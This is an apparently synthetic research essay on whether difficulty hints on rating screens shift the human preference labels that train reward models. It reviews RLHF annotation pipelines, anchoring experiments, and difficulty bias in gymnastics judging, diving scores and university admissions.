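# Do difficulty hints shift the human ratings that train reward models?

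## How preference ratings are collected, and where difficulty hints enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. After its initial training, a model has learned to continue text, including bad text, and developers use the judgements to push it towards answers that people find helpful, correct or safe. The people who judge the answers are called annotators or raters. Some are contractors, some hold a degree in the subject, and some are members of the public who vote on a website. Besides the answers, their screen usually shows instructions and form fields, and sometimes a label or a progress indicator. Any of these can give the rater an idea of how hard the question was. If that idea changes the rating, it also changes what the model learns to produce.

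*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank a language model's outputs on some criterion. Second, developers combine the judgements of raters who saw the same output. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how good any given output is. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce more outputs with high predicted scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judgements, but the raters' labels matter just as much in those methods.

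### One question through the pipeline

In an invented example, a helium balloon floats on a string tied to the floor of a closed car, and the car accelerates forward at 2 metres per second squared. Which way does the string lean, and by how many degrees from the vertical? It leans forward by about 12 degrees, though a common first guess is backward. The air in the car piles up slightly towards the rear, and the higher pressure there pushes the light balloon forward. The tangent of the angle equals the car's acceleration divided by the acceleration due to gravity.

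The developers need two answers to this question. They can get them from two different models, as Meta did for each pair when it trained Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In this example, Answer A gives the right direction and angle but hardly explains either. Answer B explains the air pressure well, over several paragraphs, but then inverts the fraction and gets 78 degrees. Both answers are deliberately middling, because a rater's judgment of a perfect or hopeless answer would be unlikely to change much.

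In a pointwise rating, the rater scores one response on an absolute scale, perhaps giving Answer A a 4 out of 5 and Answer B a 3. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA collected such ratings for *HelpSteer2*, an open dataset. At least three people scored each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the scores themselves. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because the researchers had found that this gave better calibrated scores, so even these absolute scores involved some comparison between the responses.

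To give a pairwise preference, a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Many forms also ask how much better it is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters score each response separately, then compare the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

Pointwise scores and direct choices often give different labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs both ways, at different times. The preference implied by the pointwise scores matched the direct choice in 60% of cases, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55. A difficulty hint that shifts one kind of label therefore may not shift the other.

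To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score from such a model is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues point out in their account of HelpSteer2.

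Once trained, the reward model scores new answers without a rater. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which is used to train the language model. Its input normally excludes anything else the rater saw on the screen, so a difficulty hint such as "most experts fail this" can affect the reward model only by changing the ratings used to train it.

All this assumes that the label records a preference the rater really has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often does not. They cite decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the context made salient. They also grant that a rater who compares a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one probably has a stable preference. That is less certain for the balloon pair, where a rater who knows the physics will notice the upside-down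 fraction but one who does not must judge by something else.

### What counts as a difficulty hint

A difficulty hint is any statement or cue, true or false, that suggests to a rater how hard a task was or how hard a response was to produce. "Hard" can describe three different things here. The balloon question is a hard task if few people or models can answer it. Answer B may look like hard work because it is long or took a minute to appear, although neither is strong evidence of the work behind it. The pair may also be hard to judge, depending on what the rater knows and how close the answers are.

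Judging answers can become much harder even when the task stays ordinary. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to plain prompts and to prompts personalised for an imagined user. Two raters agreed 94% of the time on the plain prompts and 40% on the personalised ones. The samples were small (35 and 24 items), but the raters' explanation is plausible. They said they could not always tell whether an answer met technical preferences that they neither shared nor fully understood. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise describes repeatedly encountering pairs that even trained annotators could not judge with confidence.

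Difficulty labels in real datasets sometimes mix these meanings. The grading template in *Anyprefer* (2025), written for an AI judge, sorts preference pairs from "very easy" to "hard" by both how close the two responses are and how difficult the question is. A rater who saw a pair tagged "hard" could not tell from the tag whether it referred to the closeness of the responses or the difficulty of the question.

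A hint also differs from the task's actual difficulty. For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard, according to the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models tested. The annotators labelled the questions honestly, but their labels were a poor guide to what the models would get wrong.

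A prompt's actual difficulty affects ratings even without a hint, and the direction of the effect depends on how researchers measure difficulty. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers sampled ten answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model and treated a low average as the sign of a hard prompt, so hard prompts had low scores by construction. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that reward scores in open preference datasets tended to rise with the difficulty of the query, for both preferred and rejected answers. Difficulty may also change how far apart two answers seem. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 mostly called the two responses nearly equal. They suggested that the prompts may have been too easy to separate the models, and also suspected the training given by a different contractor. To isolate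 the effect of hints, researchers therefore need to show the same prompt and answers with different hints, rather than compare ratings of "hard" and "easy" prompts.

A hint can be attached to the prompt or to a single response. "Most experts fail this", printed above the balloon question, is a prompt-level hint that both answers share. "This model reasoned for four minutes", printed beside Answer B alone, is a response-level hint and can favour one answer over the other. The distinction matters because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an equal rise in both cancels out.

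### Where raters can meet hints

The best documented cases are response-level cues that nobody designed as hints. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers side by side and vote. The site publishes the votes for research and model training, and uses them to build a Bradley–Terry ranking. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes what visitors see before voting. Each answer unfolds as its text arrives, and a loading indicator runs until the model has finished. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and these appear in a panel above the answer. Visitors can therefore easily see which model seems to be working harder. In the same study, identical stored texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they unfolded on screen and 29% when they appeared at once.

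A model's name could also work as a hint, since people expect more from a famous large model than from a small one. compar:IA hides the names until after the vote, but *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 19% of the site's decisive votes came from pairs that visitors had selected themselves, and another 8% from a mode that deliberately pairs a large model with a small one. Those visitors knew something about the models they were comparing, even if they didn't know which model wrote which response.

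Prompt-level hints are harder to identify. One likely source is writing the prompts. Meta's raters for Llama 3 held conversations with the models and compared two responses at every turn. As the models improved, Meta raised the complexity of the prompts to target their weak areas. If Meta told the raters about this aim, they judged answers to questions they knew were meant to be hard. Cohere had annotators write most of the prompts for its own human evaluation from scratch, and *Command A* (2025) defines complexity as the number of separate requests in a prompt. An annotator who wrote a prompt with six requests would know it was complex without a label. But the same annotators may not have rated the answers, and the prompts were for evaluation rather than reward model training.

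Some of these pipelines tag prompts by difficulty. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a language model grade each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale, then gave the top level double weight when sampling prompts. Meta sorted its prompts for human evaluation into roughly 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. Both teams used the tags to choose prompts, and neither account describes showing them to raters. A difficulty hint could reach raters this way, but that is only a possibility.

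The fullest published guidelines are those for HelpSteer3. Raters see the prompt, the instructions and two responses, with no difficulty label, but parts of the rating form relate to difficulty. Before ranking the pair, raters score how complex the language of each response is, up to a level that only a reader with postgraduate training would follow. Wang and colleagues tell them that this score should in most cases have no direct effect on the ranking, which implies that it could. Raters can also skip a task by flagging it as "beyond model capability", for instance because it requires internet access. The top mark for correctness requires a completed task, but only "within the limits of the assistant's capabilities". This clause makes a small allowance for difficulty, since a response can get a higher mark because the task is believed to be hard. The allowance covers only what a model cannot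 do at all, not what it can do with difficulty.

Some raters also see a reference answer. The question may then look easier than it was, because they no longer have to guess at the solution, or harder, if the solution is long. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), human graders saw the correct answer and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model's response matched it. These ratings were also collected for evaluation. In *Cheems* (2025), which concerns Chinese reward models, a template for comparing two model responses to a query includes a reference answer, while the guidelines for human raters describe scoring criteria and pairwise comparisons. *HREF* (2024) had human-written answers available but did not show them to its raters.

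A single line of instruction can change labels even when it has nothing to do with difficulty. While building *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, the researchers revised their instructions to tell annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The literature does not show how many rating projects include a line about difficulty. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers that used human evaluation of longer texts and found the instructions to raters in only about half of them, so the lack of any mention of a hint in a paper is weak evidence that the raters saw none.

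### The balloon question with three labels

An experiment could show three groups of raters the balloon question with the same two answers. One group would see no hint, another would see the line "most experts fail this" above the question, and the third would see "this is routine" in the same place. No published experiment appears to have randomised such a line among preference raters, and sensible people could predict opposite results.

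Telling raters that "most experts fail this" could raise or lower their ratings. Answer B got the direction right where experts supposedly go wrong, so raters may forgive its fraction error and give it a 4 instead of a 3. But raters who have just read that experts fail may also look harder for mistakes, find the 78 degrees, and then distrust Answer A's unexplained 12 as well. "This is routine" could also have either effect, because raters may judge an error in an easy calculation more harshly or may assume that both answers are right.

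The hint's effect on the pairwise vote is no easier to predict. The hint appears above both answers, so it might raise or lower raters' opinions of both and leave their choice unchanged. Or it might lead raters who cannot check the physics to choose Answer B, the longer one, because they assume a hard question deserves a long reply.

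## What anchoring experiments show, and whether a verbal hint can act as an anchor

Psychologists have studied anchoring for half a century. An anchor is a value that a person considers before judging something and that pulls the judgement towards itself. Movement towards a reference point is called assimilation, and movement away from it is called contrast. If the hint "most experts fail this" anchors the people rating the two balloon answers, this research should help predict their ratings. However, nearly all of it concerns numbers, and most of the experiments asked for facts or prices rather than ratings of quality.

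### The standard procedure

In the usual anchoring experiment, researchers ask people whether a quantity is larger or smaller than a given number, then ask them to estimate it. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives the common example of asking whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles. The river is 1,885 miles long, and people who have just considered 5,000 typically guess too high. A second group considers a low number instead, and the gap between the two groups' estimates is the anchoring effect.

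Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce an irrelevant number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

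People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence starting with 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it starting with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the full product from that result. A rater might do the same with the balloon question, working out a rough angle and judging both answers against it, even with no hint on the screen.

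### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, combined 1,280 comparisons between a high and a low anchor. The average effect was g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), where g is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation of the judgements. If marks on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, an effect of this size would put the high-anchor group about 0.8 points above the low-anchor group. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias.

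A single hint should have a smaller effect than that, because the figure compares two anchors that pull in opposite directions. Someone adding a hint to a rating form needs to know how ratings will differ from those given without it. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues separated the two comparisons in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies. The standardised effect was 0.58 in studies with a no-anchor control group and 0.91 in studies without one.

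The results in Schley and Weingarten's collection also varied widely. About 94% of the variation between them reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any new setting. Effects were smaller or absent when people happened to see a number but did not compare anything with it, when the anchor was a random number, and when it came from a different dimension, such as a width shown before an estimate of height. These findings are all evidence against the idea that a difficulty hint will act as a strong anchor.

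Differences between studies can have many causes, but an earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which a change of dimension also affected the size of the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which reports an experiment of the same size, found stronger anchoring when the anchor was more extreme or when people had to do other mental work at the same time. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor was less informative about the right answer, and among people who felt they knew the subject. A rater who knows the physics of balloons should therefore be harder to anchor than one who does not. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference in this experiment, although it was associated with smaller effects in the meta-analysis.

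Prices are probably more like ratings than river lengths are, since nobody can look up what a camera is worth to a particular buyer or exactly how many points a thin explanation deserves. In a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept for it, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random and smaller when the anchor did not fit the item being valued.

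A project could not easily protect itself by finding and dropping the raters most prone to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 9,825 participants and checked whether people swayed strongly by one anchor were also swayed by the next. The average correlation between questions was only about 0.13.

### Why anchors work, and what each explanation predicts for a rating

Psychologists still disagree about why anchors work, and whether a verbal hint can act as an anchor the way a number does depends on the explanation. To compare their explanations, suppose a rater would normally give Answer A, the correct but barely explained one, a 4. This time, the line "Most answers here score 2 out of 5" appears above it.

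Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and adjust only until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. The rater might decide that 2 is too harsh, move up to 3 and stop there because 3 seems defensible. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people also stop early because they dislike making extreme judgements when they are uncertain.

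If adjusting away from an anchor takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading that the true length was above or below a stated figure. Estimates were 1,629 km longer after high figures than after low ones with a time limit, and 1,507 km longer without one. That 122 km difference could easily be chance.

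The adjustment theory therefore has serious problems, but it has not been ruled out. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found larger effects in mentally busy people, as one would expect if adjustment takes effort, and its conclusion favours adjustment over most rival theories. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current model, but they still think another model of adjustment is the most promising way forward.

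According to the selective accessibility theory, an anchor affects what comes to mind. A rater deciding whether Answer A is better or worse than a 2 looks for reasons it might deserve a 2 and notices how little it explains. The rater still has that fault in mind when choosing a mark. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, proposed a similar process, in which people think more about the features that the anchor and the object share and less about those that differ. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified, and the results of the recent metastudy fit it poorly.

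Under scale distortion, the rater's opinion of the answer stays the same, but what each number means to them changes. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable for a giraffe, but enormous after someone has thought about 15 pounds. They then choose a smaller number to describe the same imagined animal. Similarly, a rater who has been thinking about 2s may feel that a 4 is very generous and give a 3, even though they like the answer just as much.

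If an anchor works by distorting the response scale, its effect should last only until the person considers another number on that scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare each of thirteen objects with its own random number, all on the same scale, before estimating any of them. Each estimate still leaned towards the number paired with that object, which scale distortion cannot easily explain.

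Which of these theories is right matters a good deal for training data. If a hint only changes how a rater uses the numbers, it will lower the pointwise score for Answer A but not change the choice between Answer A and Answer B. If it changes what the rater notices, the choice can also change, provided that the hint leads the rater to notice more faults in one answer than in the other.

The rater may also treat the anchor as information, which need not be a mistake. "Most answers here score 2 out of 5" suggests that the project marks strictly, and a conscientious rater might mark more strictly in response. People do read meaning into the numbers on a form. In Schwarz's *Rating scales numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels*, respondents used the numbers on a scale of success to work out what "not at all successful" meant. When the lower half of the scale ran from 0 to 5, 34%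 chose a value in that half, compared with only 13% when it ran from −5 to 0.

This explanation fits the finding that anchors have a stronger effect when they seem informative about the answer. It does not explain the result of the wheel of fortune experiment, where the number gave participants no information about Africa. But only this explanation, of the four, applies as easily to words as to numbers, so it is the most relevant to difficulty hints.

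### Difficulty hints and quality anchors

"Most answers here score 2 out of 5" is a quality anchor, because it names a point on the scale that the rater is about to use. "This was hard" is a difficulty hint, which describes the task rather than the answer and names no point on any scale. It gives raters no starting point to adjust from and no number that could distort their sense of the scale. On a strict reading of either theory, the difficulty hint should therefore do little, and the quality anchor should move ratings more. This is an inference from the theories, since none of these experiments compared the two statements directly.

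An experiment by Mochon and Frederick, described in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016), supports the inference. Each participant said whether a camera cost more or less than one of four things: $6, $900, a pack of AA batteries (which cost about $6) or a washing machine (about $900). Participants then valued the camera at $164 on average if they had considered $6, and $376 if they had considered $900. The averages were $158 after the batteries and $189 after the washing machine, a difference small enough to be chance. Naming an object with an obvious rough price did not shift valuations the way stating the price did. "This was hard" suggests a level of quality even more loosely than a washing machine suggests a price.

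An anchor can be a meaning rather than a number. Röseler and colleagues mention an experiment with such anchors, in which people judged the feelings of characters in stories. The anchors had a stronger effect under time pressure.

Harris and Speekenbrink's own experiments show that an anchor on one dimension can sometimes shift estimates on another. They asked people to estimate a wolf's weight in pounds, say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimate the giraffe's height in feet. The average height estimate was 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet in a group that had not thought about wolves, a standardised effect of 0.43. Heavy animals tend to be tall, so comparing the giraffe's weight with a wolf's may have made the giraffe seem shorter as well as lighter.

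The size of the number itself cannot explain this result. Participants typically estimated the wolf's weight at about 100 pounds, and 100 is far more than any giraffe's height in feet, so a pull towards the bare number would have raised the estimates. By the same reasoning, seeing a tag such as "difficulty: 5 out of 5" beside a quality scale that also runs to 5 is unlikely to make raters give more 5s just because of the number. If the tag affects their ratings, it will probably be because of the information it gives about the question.

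Harris and Speekenbrink did not clearly reproduce the wolf result when they replaced the wolf with random weights. Estimates of the giraffe's height were 17.1 feet with no anchor, 15.3 feet after a low weight, and 15.7 feet after a high weight, although the high weight should have raised them. The drop after the high weight was not statistically significant, and the two anchored groups did not differ reliably from each other.

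Making a comparison also seems to matter. In another of their experiments, people who had first estimated an elephant's weight in tons then estimated a giraffe's at 1,065 pounds on average, about the same as people who had not thought about elephants (1,131 pounds). When people also had to say which animal was heavier, the average rose to 1,588 pounds. Raters who only read a difficulty tag make no such comparison. A question like "Is this harder than a typical exam question?" might affect them more than the tag, because it would make them think about the task's difficulty before marking the answer.

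An anchor can sometimes affect people without a comparison question if they think it is relevant. Harris and Speekenbrink showed about 600 people a credit card bill for $1,937 and asked how much they would repay. Among those who did not repay everything, the average was $340 when the bill mentioned no minimum payment, $221 when it gave the minimum as $38.74, and $232 when it gave the same minimum as 2%, so changing the units weakened the anchor only a little. The researchers suggest that the minimum worked without a comparison question because it was clearly relevant to the decision. Raters may also think a difficulty label is relevant, especially if it comes from the people running the project.

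"Most experts fail this" falls between a difficulty hint and a quality anchor, because it suggests both that the balloon question is hard and that answers to it usually fail. Raters who read it as "expect a bad answer" have a low, non-numerical quality anchor, which would pull their ratings down and counteract any leniency towards a hard question. "This question is hard" is less likely to have that effect because it contains no reference to failure.

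### Suggested ratings on a slider

The experiment closest to an actual rating task used neither words nor numbers. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023), 246 people used an on-screen slider without numerals, most of them to rate the quality of an imaginary product. Part of the slider was marked off, and participants knew that the true quality was equally likely to be anywhere in that interval. They earned more the closer their rating was to the true quality, so their best choice was always the middle of the interval. They did this twelve times without feedback.

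Three groups saw a suggested rating on the slider, which they could accept or change. The suggestion was always at the top of the slider for one group and always at the bottom for another. Participants in the third saw the average rating from their own group of five in the previous round. Each round used a new interval, so none of these suggestions could help participants find the true quality. Two other groups saw no suggestion, and one of them did a plain slider task with no mention of quality.

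| Condition | Suggested rating | Average rating above the middle, as a share of the interval's width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain slider task | None | 0.1% |
| Rating without an anchor | None | 2.7% |
| Low anchor | Bottom of the slider | 4.9% |
| High anchor | Top of the slider | 5.8% |
| Social anchor | Group's average from the previous round | 6.9% |

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf found that, after adjusting for participants' scores on short tests of reasoning and statistics, the high anchor raised ratings by 3.4% of the interval's width compared with no anchor, and the social anchor raised them by 4.3%. The low anchor did not lower ratings and, if anything, raised them slightly.

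These effects are small. The high and social anchors each moved the average by roughly 0.15 standard deviations of the individual ratings. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, the comparison Schley and Weingarten used, is about 0.04 standard deviations. One likely reason is that participants could get almost everything they needed from the marked interval. A rater who cannot check the balloon's angle is much less certain and may rely more on any suggestion on the screen. However, each suggestion was a quality anchor in its plainest form, a mark already placed on the scale, and a remark about difficulty would have to influence ratings much less directly.

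The social anchor is more relevant than the fixed ones to a hint about what experts do. Participants also trusted it more, rating their trust at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the high anchor and 0.25 for the low one. When the group's earlier average was above the middle of the new interval, ratings rose by about a tenth of the gap, but an average below the middle had no reliable effect. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf cite earlier experiments on judgements of performance in which low anchors also had less effect than high ones. If the same holds for AI answers, telling raters to expect poor work would lower their ratings less than telling them to expect good work would raise them.

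An anchor marked on a visual scale can also push judgements away from itself. In another of their four studies, Röseler and colleagues asked people to estimate the distance between two cities by clicking on a line, with an anchor marked 40% above or below the true distance. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km, which is contrast rather than assimilation. The researchers had not predicted this, and a follow-up testing whether the visual scale was responsible was inconclusive. Many rating forms use stars or sliders, so even a quality anchor may not always pull ratings towards itself.

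It is even less certain whether anchors affect pairwise preferences at all. Röseler and colleagues appear to have been the first to look for anchoring in a choice between two options. Participants saw a grid of letters for two seconds, then chose between the true number of b's and a wrong number that was closer to an anchor. The anchor did not lead them to choose the wrong number more often. This was one study of a new task, and counting letters is very different from judging an explanation of air pressure. But a prompt-level hint, unlike the anchor in this study, favours neither answer, so anchoring alone gives little reason to expect the hint to change the vote.

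## Does knowing that a task was hard change the mark given to the performance?

A difficulty hint can change a rating without acting as an anchor, because raters may simply take the difficulty into account, as a teacher might when an exam turns out to be far too hard. Gymnastics judges, admissions officers and essay markers all mark performances whose difficulty they know, or think they know. They weren't rating AI answers, but their marks give some idea of how a rater might respond to the hint "most experts fail this".

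Some markers make allowances for difficulty. Others may let admiration raise a score that is supposed to leave difficulty out, as when a judge impressed by a daring routine also scores it as neater than it was. Still others don't take difficulty into account and mark only what they can see. On the balloon question, a rater could raise Answer B's mark from 3 to 4 because they excuse its error, or because they admire a confident explanation of something experts struggle with. A rater who neglects the hint leaves the mark at 3.

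Ignoring difficulty is a mistake only if difficulty ought to affect the rating. Someone checking whether 78 degrees is the right angle has no reason to care how many experts would get it wrong, but someone judging the model's ability should care a good deal. Rating forms for AI answers mostly focus on the answer, but raters could take a word like "quality" to refer to either the answer or the model's ability.

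### Harder routines and neater gymnastics

Elite gymnastics separates difficulty from execution more strictly than rating forms do. After a judging controversy at the 2004 Olympics, the sport's governing body split each score in two. One panel scores the routine's difficulty, with no upper limit, and another scores its execution out of 10, taking off points for errors of technique and form. The execution judges usually know how hard a routine is, because they have seen the gymnast perform it before or have just watched the warm-up, but they are not supposed to reward difficulty.

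Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, used data from the 2009 world championships in London and found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines got higher execution scores. They called this difficulty bias. Rotthoff repeated the analysis in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, using 1,239 performances from the 2013 championships in Antwerp. Average scores differ between events such as the vault and the beam, so Rotthoff converted every score into standard deviations above or below the average.

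Better gymnasts may both choose harder routines and perform them better, in which case the difficulty and execution scores would rise together even if the judges were perfectly fair. Rotthoff addresses this mainly with athlete fixed effects, which compare each gymnast only with themselves. For example, they test whether a woman who performs a harder routine on the beam than on the bars, relative to the other competitors, also gets a higher execution score on the beam. Her general ability is the same on both, so it cannot explain the difference.

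In this comparison, the linear coefficient for women was 0.195. Near the average, one extra standard deviation of difficulty was therefore associated with an execution score about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.14 to 0.20 points out of 10, depending on the apparatus. For men, the coefficient was −0.009, indistinguishable from zero.

The women's result also includes a squared term of −0.147, which makes the line bend. If D is the difficulty of a routine in standard deviations from the average, the part of the execution score that depends on difficulty is

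0.195 × D − 0.147 × D²

Going from a routine one standard deviation easier than average to an average one raises the predicted execution score by 0.34 standard deviations. Another standard deviation of difficulty adds only 0.05, and the next lowers the score by 0.25. The score peaks at about two thirds of a standard deviation above average difficulty. The effect therefore comes more from judges giving low marks to the easiest routines than from judges rewarding daring. Rotthoff calculates that Larisa Iordache, who came fourth in the women's all-around, would have come third with a harder routine on the bars. But a gymnast of that standard was probably already at a level where more difficulty adds little to the execution score or lowers it.

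A single performance may also have shaped the curve. The lowest execution score in the data is 9.14 standard deviations below the average, exactly where a zero on the women's vault would fall. If that vault also scored zero for difficulty, as a failed vault might, it would lie far from every other point and pull the left end of the curve steeply down, even if judges' admiration had no effect on the scores.

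Another limitation is that fixed effects control for a gymnast's general ability, but not her skill on a particular apparatus. A beam specialist will probably attempt a harder routine on the beam and perform it better, which would look like bias in the comparison. But men specialise too, and their scores show no such pattern. Harder routines also offer more chances to make errors, which would partly hide any bias. Rotthoff acknowledges that the ideal test would assign routine difficulty at random.

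When Rotthoff let the effect differ for women from countries with a strong record on the apparatus, it was much larger for them. For everyone else it fell to 0.118, which could be due to chance. Judges may be swayed by difficulty mainly when they already expect a gymnast to be good, or those gymnasts may perform their hardest routines best.

### Harder dives, lower scores

Diving produces the opposite pattern. McGee, Downey and Berg analysed 39,105 dives by 1,911 American high-school divers in *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions* (2023). Each judge marks a dive from 0 to 10. The organisers add up the middle three marks and multiply the total by the dive's fixed degree of difficulty, such as 1.5 for a forward one-and-a-half somersault in the tuck position. This multiplication already rewards difficulty, so the judges don't need to.

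McGee and colleagues took the score for each dive before it was multiplied by difficulty and subtracted the diver's average score. They then estimated how the difference varied with difficulty, the diver's age and the round of the competition. One extra point of difficulty was associated with a total 3.26 points lower for girls and 2.20 lower for boys, out of a possible 30. That is about one point less from each judge for girls and 0.7 less for boys. The researchers interpret this as harsher judging of harder dives.

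More likely, the divers performed the harder dives worse. McGee and colleagues cite research in which trained judges' marks closely matched video measurements such as splash height and entry angle. The rules also push high-school divers towards dives they have not mastered, since a full programme must include every direction of dive and the optional dives must reach a minimum total difficulty. Elite gymnasts have more freedom to leave out skills they perform badly. The two sports could therefore give opposite results even if the judges in both were unbiased.

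The diving data limit how large any allowance for difficulty could be. If judges were generous towards hard dives, their generosity fell far short of offsetting the drop in marks on those dives.

### What people do when they are told how easy it was

Gymnasts and divers choose what they attempt, but researchers who invent the performances can vary the difficulty themselves. Their experiments suggest that people take too little account of difficulty. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what someone did by what the person is like and give too little weight to the situation. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it affects professionals who select people for a living.

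Correcting for the situation is simple in principle. If performance is the sum of a person's ability and the ease of the task, then ability is performance minus ease. Similarly, if a figure-skating judge is known to score two tenths of a point too high, anyone can subtract two tenths.

In the first study, 23 admissions staff at a selective American university reviewed nine invented applicants to a business school and chose four. The mean grade point average (GPA) at each applicant's college was about 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6 out of 4.0, and the applicant's own GPA was 0.3 below, equal to or 0.3 above that mean. The instructions said the colleges had similar quality and selectivity, so a high mean meant only that the college graded leniently. Every application stated how far the applicant's GPA was from the college mean and listed ten classes with the average grade in each.

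The table shows the share of applicants whom the staff admitted.

| Average GPA at the college | Applicant 0.3 below average | Applicant at the average | Applicant 0.3 above average | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0% | 9% | 26% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% | 49% |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30% | 91% | 96% | 72% |

The staff admitted 72% of the applicants from lenient colleges and 12% of those from strict ones, although both groups had done equally well compared with their classmates. Even applicants with above-average grades at a strict college were slightly less likely to get in than applicants with below-average grades at a lenient one. The staff seem to have known in principle that the college average mattered. When Swift and colleagues asked how much it should count compared with the applicant's own GPA, the typical answer was "equally".

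However, the same table shows that the staff did take some account of difficulty. Two of the applicants had a GPA of about 3.3. The staff admitted the one from a college with an average of 3.0 in 87% of cases, but the one from a college with an average of 3.6 in only 30%. This is the comparison closest to a difficulty hint, because the visible achievement is the same and only the information about how hard it was differs. The correction was still far from complete, as Swift and colleagues emphasise. A grade point that came from a college's lenient grading was worth roughly half as much to an applicant as one earned by beating classmates, when it should have been worth nothing.

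In a second study, 129 executives corrected for difficulty much more fully. They played the head of an airline and rated twelve airport managers for promotion, mainly on the share of flights that left on time. At half of the airports, 85% of flights had left on time in the past, and at the other half, 70%. Managers at the easier airports were rated about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than managers at the harder ones who had done equally well relative to their airport's usual level. A ten-point increase in a manager's own on-time percentage, from 5 points below the airport's usual level to 5 above, raised the rating by about 2.5 points. Per percentage point, the manager's own performance affected the rating about seven times as much as the airport's history did.

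### Did the staff think that lenient colleges were better?

Colleges with high average grades do tend to be better. Swift and colleagues collected data on real colleges and found that average GPA correlated at 0.62 with the *US News* quality score. The admissions staff may have relied on what they knew from their jobs, regardless of the instructions, in which case their choices would not be neglect. The executives may likewise have thought that an already punctual airport was harder to improve.

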